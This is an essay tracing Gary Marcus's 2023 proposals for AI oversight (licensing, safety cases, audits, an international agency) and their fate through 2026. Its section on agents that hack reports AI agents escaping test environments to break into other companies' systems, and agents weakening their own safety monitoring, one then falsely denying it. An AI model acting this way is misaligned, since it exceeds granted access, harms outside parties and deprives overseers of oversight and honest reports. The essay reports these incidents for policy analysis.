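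Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about health. It first tries the chatbot on 2,000 volunteers, and because this is a small research release, the company only has to register it. The trial goes well, and the company decides to offer the chatbot to 100 million people. It now needs a safety case, in which it reports how often the chatbot gets drug interactions wrong and what it does when a user mentions suicide, and argues that the benefits outweigh the remaining harms.

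The outside experts notice that almost all the tests involved adults. They ask for results on children's doses. The chatbot does poorly on these, so the company makes it refer such questions to a pharmacist. The agency approves the release. Six months later, auditors find that an update has made the chatbot worse at recognising overdoses, and the agency orders the company to withdraw it. A patient who followed bad advice in the meantime can show which product it came from and sue.

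This example is invented, and it leaves the hardest decisions to the agency. Marcus did not say where a small release ends and a large one begins, what error rate is acceptable, or whether every update needs a new safety case. A health chatbot is also an easy example because it has one purpose. The maker of a general chatbot would need a safety case for medical advice, legal advice, homework, companionship and whatever else people try.

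Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, say this is one place where the comparison with medicines fits badly. The FDA approves a particular drug for a particular condition, and the drug does not change after the trial. With the most advanced AI, it is difficult even to define the product that needs approval. They also say the risks are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities. They are criticising a simplistic copy of the FDA. Marcus had told the senators that the FDA was only part of the answer and that he was no expert on designing agencies. He still suggested starting from the FDA's organisation chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks.

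In other answers, Marcus said companies should train on copyrighted work only if its owners opted in, and should pay for it. He proposed that, after a transition of perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and compensate their sources should lose legal access to copyrighted material. Asked about teenagers, he said he saw no immediate way to guarantee their safety with chatbots and thought an age limit was worth considering.

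### What he and others feared from regulation

By then an international agency had powerful supporters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence that spring, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea, but the search for a single institution faded within a year. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called for both a CERN and an IAEA for AI. Marcus was delighted but still "really, really worried".

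*Two models of AI oversight* explains Marcus's concern that governments might write rules that protected the leading companies and did too little for everyone else. He had been uneasy in May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and hardly anyone mentioned scientists. By June, he was again asking for approval and audits, along with strong liability laws so that lawsuits would supplement the agency he wanted.

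Many people suspected that Altman wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors. After sitting three feet from Altman and watching his body language, Marcus believed he was at least partly sincere. This is thin evidence, but Marcus didn't rely on it much. He wrote that Microsoft could reportedly do as it pleased with OpenAI's models, so Altman's intentions would not determine how they were used.

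In the slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, Marcus imagined two futures. In the good one, countries create a global agency in 2023 and AI later helps with medicine and climate change. In the bad one, people worried about "AI safety" and people worried about "AI ethics" cannot agree on anything, and Congress gives up in disgust. A few companies then shut out their competitors with regulation they designed, and by 2029 there are civil wars. Marcus also conceded in the slides that a voluntary international agency might not be enough in the long run.

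Other critics thought licensing would produce the capture that Marcus feared. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article published soon after the hearing, said Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023) that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that governments trying to catch them would have to watch data centres more and more closely as the cost of training fell. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

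Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models. Its developers had used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $800,000 at the lowest hourly rental price they cited, $1.44, and nearly $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10. They expected bulk buyers to pay less than the hourly rates and put the total below $1 million, which many organisations can afford. They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but said it would help for a few years at most.

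Licensing would give more power to the companies that held licences. If thousands of apps relied on the same model, a security flaw in it would affect them all, and if every employer used the same screening tool, a job applicant might be rejected everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a wider range of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test advanced models. Later that month the two also called on generative AI companies to publish transparency reports.

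*AI #16*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that licensing could hardly be unenforceable and also stifle competition. Both could happen, though, because small companies that obey the law would pay for lawyers and tests that others avoid by ignoring it.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against licences to build models, whereas Marcus wanted a review before wide deployment. Such a review is much easier to enforce, because a product with 100 million users is harder to hide than a training run. Their worry about concentration still applies, since a safety case costs money, though a start-up would not need one until it grew. Open-source models are harder to regulate under his plan. If 10,000 small companies download the same model and each offers it to 10,000 people, it reaches 100 million users without a single large release, and an agency that wanted to recall it would have to find every copy.

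## How the warning and the proposals have fared since

In October 2023, Marcus thought his position was gaining support. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, had joined Hinton and other experts in publishing proposals for governing AI. Marcus noted that they matched much of what he and Altman had asked the Senate for: safety reviews before release, audits, licences, international governance and more money for safety research.

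The experts agreed with Marcus more about remedies than about the danger. Hinton feared losing control of machines that could improve themselves. Marcus thought this worry was legitimate, but he didn't want the British government's upcoming AI summit to focus on it and neglect what criminals could do with existing LLMs.

In September 2024 Marcus published a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, in which he urged citizens to fight back. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes his complaint in the book that AI companies expect the public to absorb the damage from their products, from election misinformation to kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel". He had been optimistic when he testified, because the senators seemed to want to act, but in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) he wrote that he had "lost faith in our government"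 and that nothing substantial had come to a vote.

### No American agency and no required review

Marcus is right about Congress. The United States has no agency for AI, no outside review that a company must pass before releasing a model, and no official with general power to recall one. The closest thing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models with their makers' consent. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Biden had also ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order when he returned to office.

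Compulsory tests would not necessarily be the review Marcus wanted. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed office would let models through by default.

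On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

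The accord provides for an auditor, as Marcus had asked in 2023, but nobody outside the company can block the release of a model, and Trump described the commitments as only morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Basu also cites a New York Times report from the same day that said OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team is not much use if executives can ignore it. Marcus appeared on television that evening in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, in Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), he warned of deaths.

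### Europe and the power to recall

The European Union has come closer to what Marcus proposed. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the EU has roughly the second of the three reforms Marcus listed for Senator Kennedy but not the first.

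OpenAI used the reporting system in 2026, after its models escaped from a test and broke into part of another company's infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Its full title ends with "If We're Lucky", which suggests some doubt about the EU mandate as well.

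An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Hiring is one of those uses, so an employer who asks a chatbot to judge a job candidate, as in Marcus and Reuel's example, has about another year before the rules apply.

### Pieces of an international agency

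Nobody has created the IAAI, but governments have set up bodies that do some of the research and advisory work proposed for it. In November 2023 Britain opened a testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and other countries followed. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and a regular meeting where governments discuss AI policy. Neither the panel nor the meeting can inspect a company or order it to do anything.

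Levy's doubt that the United States, Europe and China would cooperate on an agency has held up so far, though they have cooperated on a smaller scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

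### What Altman and Amodei now want

Altman's support for licences did not last. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how much adopting a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, but the licences Altman had proposed two years earlier are a form of prior approval.

On November 30, 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Sam Altman partly returned to his 2023 position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. These thresholds resemble those he proposed in 2023, when a government agency would have issued the licences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI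 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, instead describes limits that the labs would agree on.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the memo was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He noticed that it refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity normally means how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. In 2022 Marcus rejected skill at predicting words as a measure of comprehension. Perplexity is also an awkward measure for a regulator, who cannot tell from a lower score whether a model can break into a bank's computers.

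Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for more than Altman. Under a framework his company published in June, Congress would require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. In November Amodei added evaluators who would work inside the companies and a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and that the government could also block training.

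This would fill a gap in Marcus's plan, which placed few requirements on powerful models that a laboratory did not release. The gap matters more now. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

Amodei's June plan would require tests for only four catastrophic dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The chatbot in the Belgian suicide case would have passed these tests, and the model behind it is far too small to reach the threshold. Marcus's review would have considered harms like that suicide once a product was popular enough.

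David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the makers of small custom models, unlike big labs, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. The thresholds in the June framework address much of this objection. They would exempt, for example, a start-up that adapts a downloaded model and earns $20 million a year. But safety advocates worry about such models because users can remove their safeguards.

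Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and Anthropic's conduct supports part of his objection. The company has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, but only of 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter post *AI*. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic chose the length of both delays, and Amodei himself says that only a law can make every company comply.

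An AI law still looks distant. Trump rejected greater oversight in September, as PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Reasoning and AGI

Marcus's forecasts about AI have held up less well than his proposals. At the 2023 hearing he said that AGI was not close and, in a passing guess while talking about jobs, put it "maybe" 50 years away. Most of that time has yet to pass. He also said that people would look back on the AI of the time as unreliable and limited in its reasoning, and the remark about reasoning was fair to GPT-4. But he was wrong when he told Hoffmann, after his book came out, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

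FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

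AI has also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, work that would not ordinarily count as poor reasoning. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents another refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model found with no human input. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

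Marcus can still point out that a system may be both brilliant and unreliable. A model with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of finding it at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof-checking program can discard the failures. A patient asking about a drug usually asks only once and has no program to check the answer.

Proof checkers are also symbolic software, the kind Marcus has always wanted to combine with neural networks, and he deserves some credit for that. Developers also did more than make their models bigger. They trained them to work through problems at length and gave them tools. But the neural networks came up with the arguments, and the checker only verifies them. That is much harder to reconcile with his view that LLMs were an off-ramp.

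### The 2024 elections

Marcus had feared that misinformation would make a "train wreck" of the 2024 American election. In October 2023 he also said there was a high chance that deepfakes would sway at least one of the 60 or more elections due worldwide in 2024. He mentioned Slovakia, where a fake recording had circulated before a vote, but admitted that the recording's effect was unclear.

The evidence from 2024 mostly goes against Marcus's warning. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of licensing, reviewed every case in a WIRED database of AI use in that year's elections. Half had no deceptive purpose. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. In the deceptive cases, people could have made something similar cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence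 Operations* (2024), counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no sign that they had changed a result.

A count of viral fakes misses those sent in private messages and can't measure a gradual loss of trust, so Marcus's narrower prediction, about at least one election somewhere, is hard to disprove. The train wreck predicted for one particular election did not happen. Marcus was right that machines would make lies cheap to produce, but lies already were, and producing more of them does not make voters believe them.

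### Agents that hack

Marcus's fear of giving models access to tools has held up much better. He had no incident to support it in 2023. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed an incident.

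Some cases closely match his picture of an unreliable system with too much power. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents went beyond their instructions, and the company had given them access to something important.

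Unreliability explains why agents try to enter systems they should not, but the break-ins also required skill. ChaosGPT was instructed to destroy humanity and managed only some rude tweets. The agents of 2026 had more innocent instructions but did more damage because they were much better at hacking.

In deliberate attacks, the danger comes almost entirely from the model's skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute ran the models without their usual safeguards, and the test was easier than a real attack in some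 ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a model that succeeds every time is dangerous because it is reliable, and making it follow instructions more faithfully would not help if a criminal were giving the instructions.

### Marcus in September 2026

Marcus has kept the explanation he gave Levy. In his essay on the boycott, he wrote that the trouble with current machines is that they are "too unreliable", not "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. He thinks extinction is unlikely because humans are diverse, resilient and spread around the world. He worries about catastrophes such as AI-generated pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate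 of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

Marcus now wants developers to make determinism their "central mission", meaning that a system should do the same thing every time. He observes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own, but a route planner doesn't have the tools to hack anything. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correct answers. The small networks in his 1997 experiment were deterministic once trained, and they gave the same wrong answers to the odd numbers every time.

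Marcus still thinks, as he told Senator Hawley in 2023, that lawsuits can supplement regulation but not replace it. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he made the same case against Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale, whom he accused of using liability as an argument against regulation. He wrote that airlines face both liability and regulation, and that flying would not be safe otherwise. He now counts Hawley as an ally because Hawley has backed a bipartisan framework for regulating AI.

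Marcus now wants a broader pause than he did in 2023, when he preferred to pause deployment and was happy for research to continue. He wants to pause "building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust, until its makers can ensure that it is reliable. He also wants a public boycott of generative AI, as a last resort, because he doubts that the government will act. He responds to the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China.

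Less than a week earlier, he had been more hesitant. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Marcus replied in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that he could see arguments for and against a pause. He opposed the bill because the ban would be permanent and would bind only the United States. He also thought its sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure whether a machine has matched human abilities. In his view, they focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on present ones.

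Marcus still wanted the agency he had described to the Senate. For the most advanced systems, he preferred a rule suggested by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which a company could develop a more powerful system only after showing "a capable independent authority" that it had sufficient control and oversight. This closely resembles the safety case Marcus proposed in 2023, but a company would need it before building the system as well as before selling it to 100 million people.
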